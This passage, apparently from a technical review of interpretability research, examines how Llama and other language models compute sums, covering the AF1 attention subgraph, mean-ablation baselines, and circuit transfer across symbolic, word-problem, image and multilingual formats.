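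They then tightened the restrictions on A+B+C in three steps:

1. They lengthened the wait and left the rest of the model alone. Faithfulness, here the share of the full model's correct answers that survive, stayed high up to 15 layers and collapsed at 16.
2. With the wait fixed at 15 layers, they stopped every token except the last from attending to other tokens in the remaining layers. Performance did not fall.
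3. They shortened the period in which the final token could attend to the others. Two layers were enough.

The resulting subgraph is called All-for-One, or AF1. Layers 0–14 are a waiting period for the tokens, the final token receives the operands in layers 15 and 16, and from layer 17 on the answer is computed only at that token. The paper gives the number of waiting layers as 14 at one point, but layers 0–14 make 15. AF1's faithfulness on A+B+C is 0.995.

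AF1 shows that the model doesn't need to compute 42 + 20 at the second operand and add 15 later, because CAMA would have erased a subtotal of 62 from that position. *Memory or Reasoning?* reports a similar result for longer expressions with mixed operators, where information gathers at the last token without step-by-step computation at earlier tokens, except in some expressions.

AF1 needs only a few of the 64 attention heads in layers 15 and 16. Heads were removed one at a time, always starting with the one whose removal did the least damage. With five heads left, AF1 still answered 95.5% of A+B+C prompts correctly. From the final token, head 21 in layer 16 attended to the first operand, head 13 in layer 15 to the second, and head 3 in layer 15 to the third. On A+B−C, AF1 needed eight heads, including these three, to stay at 95%. Repeating the removal in the otherwise unrestricted model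 left the same five heads for A+B+C, with 98.8% accuracy. AF1 therefore seems to use the model's normal route rather than a workaround.

A separate check used the full model and cut only the final token's attention to the other tokens, one layer at a time. Cutting it in layer 15 sharply reduced accuracy on every symbolic task, and cutting it in layer 16 did so on all but two. Layer 13 also mattered for A−B+C and A−B−C. This is puzzling because AF1 averages over layer 13 and still scores 0.995 on A−B−C, and the paper doesn't explain it.

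Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found nearly the same boundary in the same model without any averaging. On prompts of the form "Calculate: a+b = " with numbers up to 999, switching off all attention from layer 17 onwards reduced accuracy to about zero, while switching it off from layer 18 onwards preserved at least 99.9% of the correct answers. Yan's setup counts layers from 1, so the last layer whose attention matters is layer 16 in Mamidanna and colleagues' numbering, though elsewhere Yan puts the boundary one layer earlier. These results support the third stage of AF1, in which the final token needs no further information from other tokens, but they don't test whether the other tokens can wait for 15 layers.

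### Other operations and other models

Mamidanna and colleagues kept the same layer settings for the other symbolic templates and for Llama 3.1 8B. All operands ranged from 0 to 100.

| Template | Llama 3 8B: accuracy | AF1 faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | AF1 faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+B+C | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| A+B−C | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.956 | 0.974 |
| A−B+C | 0.296 | 0.312 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
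| A−B−C | 0.748 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| A+B | 0.962 | 0.854 | 0.953 | 0.771 |
| A−B | 0.899 | 0.987 | 0.518 | 0.889 |
| A×B | 0.937 | 0.710 | 0.737 | 0.503 |
| A÷B | 0.966 | 0.887 | 0.814 | 0.779 |

The score is low on A−B+C, where the full model also has low accuracy. The authors suspect that Llama 3 8B has no consistent method for these prompts. Llama 3.1 8B can solve them, and AF1 works in that model.

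AF1 loses more on A+B than on A+B+C, which is odd because A+B+C is the harder task. But the templates also differ in format. The three-operand prompts have spaces around the operators and end in a space, while "A+B=" has no spaces and ends in the equals sign. The study doesn't vary the spacing separately, so it's unclear how much this matters. AF1 loses the most on multiplication, where in Llama 3.1 8B it misses about half of the products the full model gets right.

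Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J fit the scheme less well. Their tokens can wait for only about 11 layers before performance drops badly, though the drop is more gradual. The final token also needs more layers to collect the operands. Both models were given nine waiting layers, followed by seven transfer layers in Pythia and eight in GPT-J. The transfer in GPT-J therefore occupies layers 9–16, which overlap with layers 11–18, where Stolfo and colleagues found large effects of attention.

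| Model | A+B | A−B | A×B | A÷B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.620 | 0.551 | 0.780 | 0.490 |
| GPT-J | 0.647 | 0.506 | 0.794 | 0.440 |

The multiplication scores look good, but they cover only the minority of prompts that the full models answer correctly (13.1% for Pythia and 31.6% for GPT-J). Under the restriction, both models lose a third or more of the additions they otherwise get right. All four models may use the same general route through the final token, but only the Llama models still perform well when restricted to such a small part of it.

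### Changing the wording

To test transfer, Mamidanna and colleagues kept AF1's layer settings in Llama 3 8B and changed the template. The wordings below are for addition. The subtraction versions make changes such as replacing "sum" with "difference" or having John give away some of his cookies.

| Template | A+B: accuracy | AF1 faithfulness | A−B: accuracy | AF1 faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
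| "A+B=" | 0.962 | 0.854 | 0.899 | 0.987 |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| "What is the sum of A and B? Answer:" | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| "If you add A to B, you will get" | 0.999 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.905 |
| "John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have" | 0.998 | 0.005 | 0.994 | 0.020 |
| "a = A; b = B; print(a + b) # should print" | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.020 |

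AF1 does better on the first three rewordings of addition than on "A+B=". This may be because all the reworded prompts end in a space, like the A+B+C template used in the search, and not because the mechanism works better with words. The word problems and programs also end in a space, so the ending can't explain why they fail. Length can't explain it either, since the question template is almost as long as the cookie story.

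The garbled instruction "If you subtract A to B" has the lowest score among the successful rewordings, 0.905. The full model still computes A−B every time, but the wording may be less typical of the text the model relies on for direct sums.

Mamidanna and colleagues write in the abstract of the conference version that the subgraph "works on a variety of input styles". It does work on the styles that state the operation and both operands in a single phrase, but it fails almost completely on the other two. The evidence for both results is thin, because they tested only one wording per style and operation, in one model. Measuring performance on word problems in general would require many stories, and it would be useful to know whether AF1 already fails on "The sum of 42 cookies and 20 cookies is".

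Yan's results suggest that transfer can vary even between simple rewordings of a prompt. Using the "Calculate:" template, Yan found directions in the final token's state that change a single digit of the answer, for example turning 423 into 453. Yan then applied these directions to three paraphrases of the template. The results were close to the original for two of them and markedly worse for the third. Yan doesn't investigate why.

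### Missing understanding or a different route

Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that word problems and Python require semantic understanding, and that AF1 lacks the components for it. This is a natural reading of the table, but it fits poorly with how CAMA works.

Every prompt in the cookie template contains the word "Together". If the model has identified the operation as addition by layer 14, it has done so on every prompt in the average, so the average should still contain that information. This assumes that the averages for the cookie template come from cookie prompts, as the paper's general procedure implies. CAMA should instead erase information about particular operands at positions other than their own. The prompt "If you add 42 to 20, you will get" also requires some understanding of English, and AF1 handles it almost perfectly.

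The authors' explanation could still hold if the model interprets the story at layer 15 or later. From that layer on, AF1 stops all tokens except the last from attending to one another, so they can't combine "John", "Jane" and "Together". But there is evidence that the model interprets the story earlier. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, studied the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B on short word problems that it had to answer without writing out steps. They copied the final token's state from a problem that required 5 + 3 into one that required 11 − 7. The probability of 18, the result of applying the first problem's addition to the second problem's numbers, peaked when they copied the state at layer 14. At layer 15 it fell, and the probability of 8, the first problem's answer, rose. By layer 18 the prediction had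 settled on 8.

In that model, then, the operation reaches the final token in layers 13–14, and the operands reach it in layers 15–16. The operation arrives during AF1's waiting period, and averaging should preserve it because it is the same in every prompt of a template. This may also explain the puzzling result for layer 13. If that layer carries the operators in A−B−C, cutting its attention in the full model removes them, while CAMA leaves them in place.

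The ablation's design suggests another explanation, which Mamidanna and colleagues do not test. AF1 works only if each operand stays at its own position until layer 15 and then moves directly to the final token. In a word problem, the final token might collect the operands before layer 15, in which case CAMA erases them, or after layer 16, when AF1 has cut it off from the other tokens. The operands might also pass through an intermediate token. In "John has 42 cookies", the token "cookies" could take in 42 in an early layer, and the final token could later collect it from there. CAMA would then replace the information about 42 at "cookies" with an average over all the possible numbers.

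Cheng and colleagues found that the operands reach the final token in exactly the two layers that AF1 leaves open, which makes early or late arrival less likely. Their results don't show which position the operands come from, so a relay through "cookies" remains possible. Both failed templates attach each number to a person or a variable and then require a result in terms of those people or variables. In the program, the obvious relay is the second "a", inside the print statement.

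Research on other tasks shows that such relays can exist. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how models answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" after reading a list of people and foods. They summarise earlier work in which models gather information about a whole group, such as Pete and jam, at the group's last item. In "John has 42 cookies", the last item would be "cookies". *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) describes a model trained on 17-line programs made up almost entirely of variable assignments. Its attention heads learned to track variables by passing information between positions. Neither study involves sums, and the second uses a model trained only for that task.

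Surrounding tokens can also affect the answer without storing the item. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to repeat a name from the prompt. They blocked the surrounding tokens from attending to the name, but let the position that produced the answer attend to it. Almost half the time, the model gave a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five templates, it often gave a wrong name or none, and the answering position attended much less to the right name than it did without the block. CAMA removes less information, since "cookies" keeps an average trace of having followed a number. But if the final token needs a trace of 42 in particular to find the right number, the average won't help.

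There is also evidence against a relay. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) trained simple classifiers to read information from the position just before the answer in Llama 3.3 70B. On grade-school word problems, the classifiers could identify the operands only from layer 40 of 80 onward, and Qu and Gomes find that attention brings the operands to that position directly from the number tokens. If the 8B model does the same, AF1 should have had access to the operands in the cookie story. The larger model may work differently, but given this evidence, the relay is only a hypothesis worth testing.

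If the formats differ in the route to the final calculation, the calculation itself could still be the same in all of them. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* reports late-layer neurons shared across symbolic arithmetic, word problems and code.

### The sweep that would decide it

Repeating the search on the failed templates would distinguish between most of these explanations. The grids in the appendix to the September 2025 preprint cover all combinations of waiting and transfer lengths in all four models, but only for symbolic two- and three-operand prompts.

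Two sweeps are necessary. One repeats the paper's first step on the cookie and Python templates, varying the length of the wait and leaving attention normal afterwards. The other is the full grid, in which only the final token can attend to other tokens after the wait.

| Outcome on the failed template | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The grid succeeds with 15 waiting layers if the transfer continues past layer 16 | The operands arrive late |
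| The grid succeeds only with a shorter wait | The final token collects the operands early |
| A shorter wait succeeds with normal attention afterwards, but no setting in the grid does | The operands pass through other tokens |
| 15 waiting layers succeed with normal attention afterwards, but no setting in the grid does | Other tokens have to exchange information after layer 14: operands, or their interpretation of the story |

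Missing semantic understanding would be a plausible explanation for only the last of these outcomes. The grid alone couldn't detect a relay, because it blocks "cookies" from attending to 42 however short the wait. It also becomes unreliable when the wait is very short. Even on A+B+C, performance fell when the attention limits began at layer 6 or earlier, apparently because the tokens hadn't yet picked up enough general context from one another.

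The paper reports only how many answers are right, but the wrong answers would help show what information is lost. If AF1's answers to the cookie problem rise with Jane's cookies but ignore John's, only John's number is lost. If they vary with neither, both operands are lost. An answer of 22 for 42 and 20 would mean that AF1 had both operands but lost the operation.

### Dependence on the baseline

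All of AF1's scores depend on the averages that stand in for the first 15 layers. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four other ways to make the tokens wait:

- use each token's original vector, without any processing;
- average over prompts of the same length in which all the other tokens are random words or fragments;
- run the early layers with each token attending only to itself and the opening marker;
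- run each token through the early layers on its own, preceded only by that marker.

Each method gave a faithfulness of zero. The original vectors are not in the form that layer 15 normally receives. In the last two methods, a token such as 20 goes through the usual layers but never receives the information that it is the second number in a sum.

The average over random tokens is the most informative comparison because it differs from CAMA only in the choice of prompts. Both methods keep the token itself and remove the other operands, but CAMA, which averages over sums, scores 0.995, while the average over random tokens scores zero. The later layers therefore depend heavily on the context that tokens acquire from one another during the "wait". Mamidanna and colleagues write that no interaction between tokens is necessary in the layers of the "wait", which is too strong. Tokens can exchange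 information about particular operands afterwards, but the computation still requires the general context, which CAMA supplies from the full model's runs on other prompts.

If each template has its own averages, a score of 1.000 in the transfer table for "The sum of A and B is" means that the route from layer 15 onwards also works for that template. The score is weak evidence about whether the first 15 layers do the same thing for both wordings, because the full model has already done those layers' computation for each.

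The failures could also be partly artefacts of averaging. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero, another common replacement value, is arbitrary for the model. An average has a milder form of this problem, because averaging many states may give one that the model never produces. One alternative the paper lists is to use the activation from a single different prompt, so that every replacement is a state the model has actually produced.

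Applying this to one token would test the relay directly. The researcher runs the full model on "John has 42 cookies. Jane has 20 cookies. Together they have" and replaces the state at the first "cookies" after layer 14 with its state from a prompt in which John has 57. If the model then answers 77, it has taken John's number from "cookies". If it still answers 62, the number probably came from the token 42 or another token.

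## Finding a circuit in each format and applying it to the others

Mamidanna and colleagues searched for AF1 on one template and then tested it on others. When it failed on word problems, they had no word-problem circuit to compare it with. Other researchers search each format separately. They find one circuit using sums written in digits and another using sums written in number words, count the connections the circuits share, and run each circuit on the other's prompts. The results form a grid with a row for each circuit and a column for each kind of prompt, and the diagonal shows how well each circuit does on the kind of prompt used to find it.

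### How a connection gets its score

Kisako and colleagues filled in such a grid for ten tasks in each of five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and three sizes of Qwen3. Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and MLPs. To rank the connections they use edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, a version of attribution patching that averages the slope along a path between two prompts. A connection from component $i$ to a later component $j$ gets the score

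$$s_{i\to j} = \big(h_i(x)-h_i(x')\big)\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\nabla_{h_j}\,m\Big(x'+\tfrac{k}{T}(x-x')\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the clean prompt, $x'$ is a corrupted prompt with a different answer, and $h_i$ is the output of the sending component. For most tasks, $m$ is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer. The sum averages the slope of $m$ at the receiving component over $T = 5$ points on the line between the two prompts' token vectors. A connection scores high if the sending component's output differs between the prompts and $m$ is sensitive to that difference at the receiving component.

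The main circuits contain the 2.5% of connections with the largest absolute scores. They don't specify token positions, because prompts for different tasks have different lengths. A head that fetches an operand from the third token in one format and the twentieth in another can thus count as the same connection. AF1 was stricter because it fixed which tokens could exchange information in which layers.

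### The same expression, with and without calculation

Four of the ten tasks use the same three-term expressions, such as 2 * 12 + 3. The model has to calculate the result in digits, calculate it in number words, write the expression out in words, or turn the words back into digits. A fifth task uses school word problems, and in a sixth the model has to identify which term of an expression to calculate first. The other four test English grammar and vocabulary.

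Most pairs of circuits overlap little. The overlap is relatively high between the two calculation tasks and between the two conversion tasks. It is not notably high between calculating 2 * 12 + 3 and writing it out, although the input expression is the same. This suggests that the circuits depend more on the task than on the symbols in the input.

The faithfulness scores also support this, though less clearly. The table gives several circuits' scores on calculations written in digits, not divided by the target's own score.

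| Circuit found on | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating in digits | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Calculating in number words | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Writing the expression out | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Choosing the first term to calculate | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

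In Llama and the Qwen models, the number-word circuit does nearly as well on digits as the digits circuit. But the digits circuit recovers only about 60% of the model's preference on digits. The published heatmaps divide by that figure, which makes the transfer look more complete than it is. The two formats could still differ in the 40% that neither circuit captures. In Gemma, the number-word circuit does no better on digits than the writing-out circuit. Gemma also gets only 41% of the number-word calculations right, so its number-word circuit may not describe a working method.

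In most of the models, the circuit for choosing the first term does no better on calculations than the circuit for subject–verb agreement, even though choosing the first term looks like a step in evaluating an expression such as 6 + 2 * 5. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models may not work through an expression term by term as a person would.

### Why writing out partly transfers

In Llama, the writing-out circuit recovers 0.41 on calculations in digits, 71% of what the digits circuit recovers, even though writing out requires no calculation. It also scores 0.98 on its own task, which is consistent with Kisako and colleagues' suspicion that a circuit of this fixed size has more connections than the task needs.

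With adaptive circuits, each just large enough to score 0.85, the conversion circuits did worse on other tasks in Qwen3-8B, the model for which they show the results. This also fits their explanation, but the adaptive rule changes the size of every circuit, and a smaller circuit will usually transfer less well whatever it contains. The writing-out circuit shrinks, because it already scored well above 0.85 at 2.5%, and the digits circuit grows.

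The partial transfer may also arise because Kisako and colleagues score only the first token of each answer. The written-out form of 2 * 12 + 3 begins with "two", so a circuit can do well on this task just by delivering the first number. Calculating the result also requires the first number, so both tasks could share the machinery that carries an operand to the final token. When Kisako and colleagues scored complete answers in Qwen3-8B, the number-word calculation circuit did worse on the conversion tasks, as one would expect if it had mainly supplied the first number.

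Transfer in the opposite direction, from digits to writing out, gives better evidence that the tasks differ. The digits circuit is unlikely to have spare connections, since it doesn't fully account for its own task. On writing out, it scores 0.46 in Llama, 0.40 in Qwen3-8B and 0.12 in Qwen3-1.7B, while the writing-out circuits score at least 0.95 on that task.

First-token scoring also limits what the study can show about calculation. Qwen and Gemma write numbers digit by digit, so for an answer of 27 the score covers only the 2, or at most "twenty" when the answer is in words. The similar circuits for digits and words may therefore compute only the leading part of the answer, and the models could still find the last digit differently in each format.

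### Word problems the model can't solve

In the same grid, Llama's digits circuit scores 0.60 on word problems, slightly more than on its own task, but AF1 kept almost none of the correct answers to the cookie story. The two results don't really conflict, because the word problems are so different. Llama 3 8B solves nearly every cookie problem. Kisako and colleagues use GSM-Plus, a set of altered school problems that often take several steps, and Llama 3.1 8B gets 11.4% of them right when it has to answer immediately.

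It is unclear what the score measures on the other 88.6% of problems. The corrupted prompt changes a number, for example from 16 eggs a day to 10. The model can rank the original problem's answer above the altered problem's answer even when neither is its top prediction, perhaps because some numbers look more plausible after others. The writing-out circuit scores 0.69 on these problems, higher than the digits circuit, which suggests that much of this ranking doesn't come from calculation. Qwen3-8B gets 36.8% of the problems right, and there the digits circuit scores 0.80 and the writing-out circuit 0.78.

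Kisako and colleagues treat the word problems only as a reference point and say that the model's low accuracy on them weakens any conclusion. One-step stories would be a better test because the model can solve them and AF1 has already failed on them.

### Different connections, same performance

Rai and colleagues built the same kind of grid for smaller changes of format. They studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the only one of their three models that could do the arithmetic reliably, with five kinds of prompt. Two use symbols, as in "10 + 50 =" and "10 + 30 + 20 =". The other three pose a two-number sum as a question, using "the addition of", "the sum of" and "how much is".

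They found each circuit with 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of connections, and tested it on another 200 prompts. They compared only the five pairs of prompt types that differ in one respect.

| Prompts compared | Overlap | Borrowed circuits score | Own circuits score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two and three operands | 0.36 | 0.90–0.93 | 0.90–0.93 |
| Symbols and "What is the addition of" | 0.35 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.93–0.97 |
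| The three questions (three pairs) | 0.51–0.56 | 0.96–1.03 | 0.97–1.00 |

By their criterion, three of the five pairs transfer in both directions, two in only one, and none in neither. But no borrowed circuit falls more than about 0.03 short of the target's own. Such a gap can count as a failure only because the noise floor for arithmetic is so low. For practical purposes, the five circuits are interchangeable. (The paper presents two and three operands as an example of one-way transfer, which is hard to square with its own table, where both circuits score 0.90 on three-operand sums.)

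Circuits do not always transfer even when the wording changes only slightly. Rai and colleagues tested 136 pairs across four tasks and three models, and only 43 transferred in both directions, while 86 transferred in one direction and seven in neither. In the Mary-and-John task, replacing the names with "Person X" and "Person Y" made transfer fail in both directions in all three models. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for recalling what is in the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the last box, compared with 0.93 for the circuit dedicated to those questions. Arithmetic seems to be one of the more stable tasks, at least for plain questions, but the study includes no stories or code.

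The practical maximum for overlap is well below 1, which helps explain why circuits that work equally well have low overlap figures. When Rai and colleagues split the prompts of a single kind in half and found a circuit on each half, the two circuits overlapped by only 0.58. Random sets of the same size overlap by 0.026. Rewording a question therefore changes the circuit hardly more than drawing a new sample of prompts does. Switching from symbols to a question changes it more, reducing the overlap to 0.35, but each circuit still works on the other's prompts.

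Either the shared connections account for most of the circuit's performance, or the model has several sets of connections that can each produce the answer, so a circuit need not be unique. Kisako and colleagues lean towards the first explanation for their low overlaps. Running the model with only the shared connections could test it, but neither study does this for sums.

### Pooling templates or intersecting their circuits

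A researcher who wants a general addition circuit might pool many kinds of prompts and search once, as Stolfo and colleagues did with six wordings. This can go wrong, as it did with the mixture of sums and boxes described earlier, where one circuit worked on both tasks even though the circuit found for each task separately was useless on the other.

All three of those circuits had the same size, the top 5% of connections, and Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts for each, half from either task in the case of the mixture. The joint circuit even did better on boxes than the dedicated one, with 0.70 against 0.60. Its connections came from these places:

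| Also in the separate circuit for | Share of the joint circuit |
|---|---|
| Both tasks | 28% |
| Sums only | 15% |
| Boxes only | 55% |
| Neither task | 2% |

The joint circuit seems to contain two mechanisms, since a single mechanism for both tasks would probably put most of the connections in the top row, and most are not there. Both fit because sums need far fewer connections than the 5% allowed. The joint circuit matches the dedicated circuit's 0.92 on sums, although fewer than half of the joint circuit's connections come from the dedicated one.

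The outcome also depends on the search method. With plain edge attribution patching, which uses the slope at one point instead of averaging slopes along a path, the joint circuit scored 0.71 on sums but only 0.08 on boxes. Rai and colleagues therefore say only that mechanisms can merge, not that they generally do.

A high score on pooled templates therefore doesn't prove that the templates share a mechanism. But pooling symbolic prompts with simple questions looks fairly safe in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, because the circuit found on each format also works on the other.

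Rai and colleagues also tried to detect mixtures automatically by grouping prompts with similar connection scores. Given only the number of groups, the procedure perfectly separated two-operand from three-operand sums, and prompts written in symbols from those written as questions. But in both cases, the circuit found on one kind of prompt also works on the other, so different connection scores are not enough to show that the model calculates differently. They treat the groups only as hypotheses to test.

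In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) instead looked for what separately found circuits had in common. They studied how four small models detect errors in arithmetic. Each prompt contains a short word problem and a worked solution, and ends with "The above reasoning is", which the model should complete with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". The error is either in the equation ("5 + 8 = 16", followed by "13 apples") or in the final answer ("5 + 8 = 13", followed by "16 apples").

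The researchers wrote eight templates and found a circuit for each, adding connections until the circuit recovered between 99% and 101% of the model's preference. Each circuit needed 100 to 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total. Unlike the circuits in the grids above, these specify token positions. Since the equation appears in a different place in each template, they gave matching tokens a shared label, such as "first digit of the result".

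For each connection $e$, they then computed the share of the eight circuits $C_1, \dots, C_8$ that contain it:

$$f(e) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\mathbf{1}[e \in C_i]$$

and kept the connections for which $f(e)$ reached a threshold $\tau$. At $\tau = 1/8$ this is the union of all the circuits, which has the same weakness as pooling. At $\tau = 8/8$ only connections found in every circuit remain.

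A threshold above one half keeps a circuit from combining separate mechanisms that serve different templates. Suppose a model used one mechanism for four templates and an unrelated one for the other four. A threshold of 5/8 would discard both, and the remaining circuit would fail on all eight templates. If the split were five to three, the threshold would keep only the mechanism used for five templates, and the circuit would fail on the other three. If a circuit built with such a threshold works on all eight templates, that is therefore good evidence of a common mechanism.

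In Qwen2.5 1.5B, 53 connections appeared in all eight circuits for errors in the final answer, and these alone recovered almost all of the model's preference on average across the templates. For errors in the equation, the threshold had to be lowered to include connections found in at least five of the eight circuits, which gave 245 connections. The result covers a narrow range of formats, because all eight templates tell a short story, state the equation in symbols, and end with the same words.

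The same study also tested the shared connections on their own. The circuits for the two kinds of error share 49 of their 249 distinct connections, an overlap of only 0.20. Yet those 49 alone recovered 79% of the model's preference on errors in the equation and 83% on errors in the answer. This doesn't always hold. In the mathematics-trained version of the same model, the circuits shared 20 connections, which recovered 47%.

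### Sums in text and in pictures

A bigger change of format is to show the model a picture of the calculation. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) did this in *Same Task, Different Circuits* with three models that accept both images and text. One of their five tasks was arithmetic on pairs of two-digit numbers. The model received the calculation either as text or as an image of black characters on a white background, along with a question asking for the result.

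Their circuits consist of attention heads and individual neurons at particular positions. They divided each circuit into three parts, according to whether the components work at the calculation itself, at the question, or at the final token. They then compared the text circuit with the image circuit, rescaling the overlap so that 0 is what random circuits of the same sizes would give:

$$\text{normalised overlap} = \frac{\text{overlap} - \text{overlap}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \text{overlap}_{\text{random}}}$$

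Averaged over the five tasks and three models, it was close to zero at the calculation (or other data the task supplied), 12% at the question, and 38% at the final token.

They then replaced one of the text circuit's three parts with the corresponding part of the image circuit and ran the result on text prompts. They also did the reverse with image prompts. As in the grids, the swap changes only which components are in the circuit, and all the activations come from the prompt being tested. Swapping the parts at the question or the final token had little effect on faithfulness, but swapping the parts that read the data reduced it to the level of random components. This held across the tasks, including arithmetic.

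For sums, this suggests that the model needs different components to read "56 + 14" from an image than from text, but can produce the answer at the final token with the components from either circuit. Swapping components at the question tokens is less informative because the arithmetic question is the same in every prompt, so those tokens matter only if information about the numbers passes through them.

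Nikankin and colleagues conclude that different components perform similar functions in the two circuits, which would mean the model has redundant parts. Alternatively, the 38% of components that the circuits share at the final token could perform most of the computation, as the shared core does in error detection. The swap can't distinguish these explanations because each exchanged part still contains the shared components.

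Pixtral 12B answered only 26% of the text sums and 23% of the image sums correctly, so its circuits are weak evidence of how a model adds. The other two models each got 99% right in text, and 68% and 88% in images. All three models write numbers digit by digit, so the circuits cover only the first digit of the answer.

Even so, the result resembles one possible explanation for AF1's failures, which is that formats differ in how the numbers reach the final calculation but share the calculation itself. A story about cookies is much closer to "42+20=" than an image is, so it would be surprising if stories needed separate components at the final token when images don't. Nobody has done the same three-way exchange between symbols and stories.

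Nikankin and colleagues also found a reason why images are harder. As an image passes through the layers, its vectors gradually come to resemble those of the equivalent text, but mostly after the model has moved information from them to later tokens. Copying the vectors from later layers into earlier ones raised accuracy on images by an average of 4.6 percentage points over the five tasks, closing about a third of the gap between images and text.

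### Computing a sum and checking it

A similar delay may explain why models that can add often fail to notice a wrong sum. Bertolazzi and colleagues cut their prompts off at the equals sign, as in "... 5 + 8 =", and searched for the circuits that produce 13. All four models gave the right result every time. The researchers again kept only the connections that appeared in the circuits for all eight templates. Most of these were in the higher layers, whereas the error-detection circuits were concentrated in the middle layers, at the tokens of the final answer.

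The middle layers contain attention heads that Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads. These heads respond when the digits of the stated result match those of the final answer, whether or not the result is correct. The models should therefore miss an error that appears in both places, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."

| Model | Error in the equation only | Same error in both places |
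|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

The model scores only if it judges both the wrong solution and its corrected version correctly. One experiment on Qwen2.5 1.5B replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with scaled-up patterns from a prompt that had an error only in the equation. This made the model much better at catching the repeated error. Six randomly chosen heads served as the control.

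A model that can compute 5 + 8 doesn't automatically use that ability to check "5 + 8 = 16". Bertolazzi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the correct result from the residual stream. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the classifiers succeeded only in the higher layers, after the model had compared the digits. When the researchers added the layer 22 state at the first digit of the stated result to layer 1 at the second digit, the model caught far more of the repeated errors, an improvement they reported as around 81%. The model can evidently use the correct result for checking if it is available in an early enough layer.

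Timing may not fully explain why the models fail to catch errors. Classifiers could partly decode the result of the arithmetic from the middle layers of both Phi-3 Mini, the best model at catching repeated errors, and Qwen2.5-Math, the worst. Adding the state also helped Llama 3.2 3B much less than the other models. The claim that computing and checking are separate rests mainly on where the two circuits are located. Bertolazzi and colleagues did not run the computation circuit on the checking task, so how much of it the models could reuse there remains untested.

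## Predicting accuracy in a new format from use of the numeric circuit

De Varda and colleagues looked for a way to predict which sums written in words a model will get wrong, which swapping circuits between formats can't do because it gives one score for a whole set of prompts. They found the neurons that matter most when a model does sums in digits, then measured how much the model relies on them for each sum in words. In most of their models, heavier reliance goes with correct answers, although the link is moderate and has several possible explanations.

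### A score for each problem

They tested 13 base models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on a fixed set of 2,000 additions and subtractions. The problems have two or three terms and operands of two or three digits, and half of them require a carry. Each problem appears in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words (in Italian, for example, "quarantaquattro più ventidue fa"), each time after one solved example in the same format.

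The researchers used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron at the final token, pairing each problem with a version that has its signs flipped, as in 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. The 1% of neurons with the highest average scores on digits form the numeric circuit, $S$. For a problem $x$ in words, the loading is the sum of the scores of those neurons on that problem:

$$\text{loading}(x) = \sum_{i \in S} \text{attrib}_i(x)$$

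Suppose the circuit had three neurons, with scores of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.03. The loading would be the sum, 0.28, an estimate that patching all three would move the model 28% of the way from its minus answer to its plus answer. If the loading were 0.04, nearly all of the preference would have to come from outside the circuit.

Attribution patching normally compares the correct answers to the two prompts, here 66 and 22, but De Varda and colleagues compare the model's own two answers. A model that reads the sums in words might answer 64 and 24. Scores based on 66 and 22 would then identify neurons that could have helped produce the right answers and miss the ones that produced the wrong ones. Using the model's answers also keeps the correct answer out of the definition of loading, which would otherwise have a built-in connection to accuracy. The method can't handle problems where the model gives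 the same answer to both prompts, so the researchers drop them, which excludes failures where the model ignores the operator.

### Formats, models and single problems

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with numeric circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy, across models | Models in which loading significantly predicts correct answers | Median correlation for single problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
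| Digits | 87.4% | – | – | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 | 12 of 13 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 | 11 of 13 | 0.32 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) | 9 of 13 | 0.29 |

The models do better on formats whose circuits share more neurons with the circuit for digits. Ranking the formats by overlap gives the same order in every model as it does on average. Even the lowest average overlap is far above the 0.005 expected by chance for circuits of this size.

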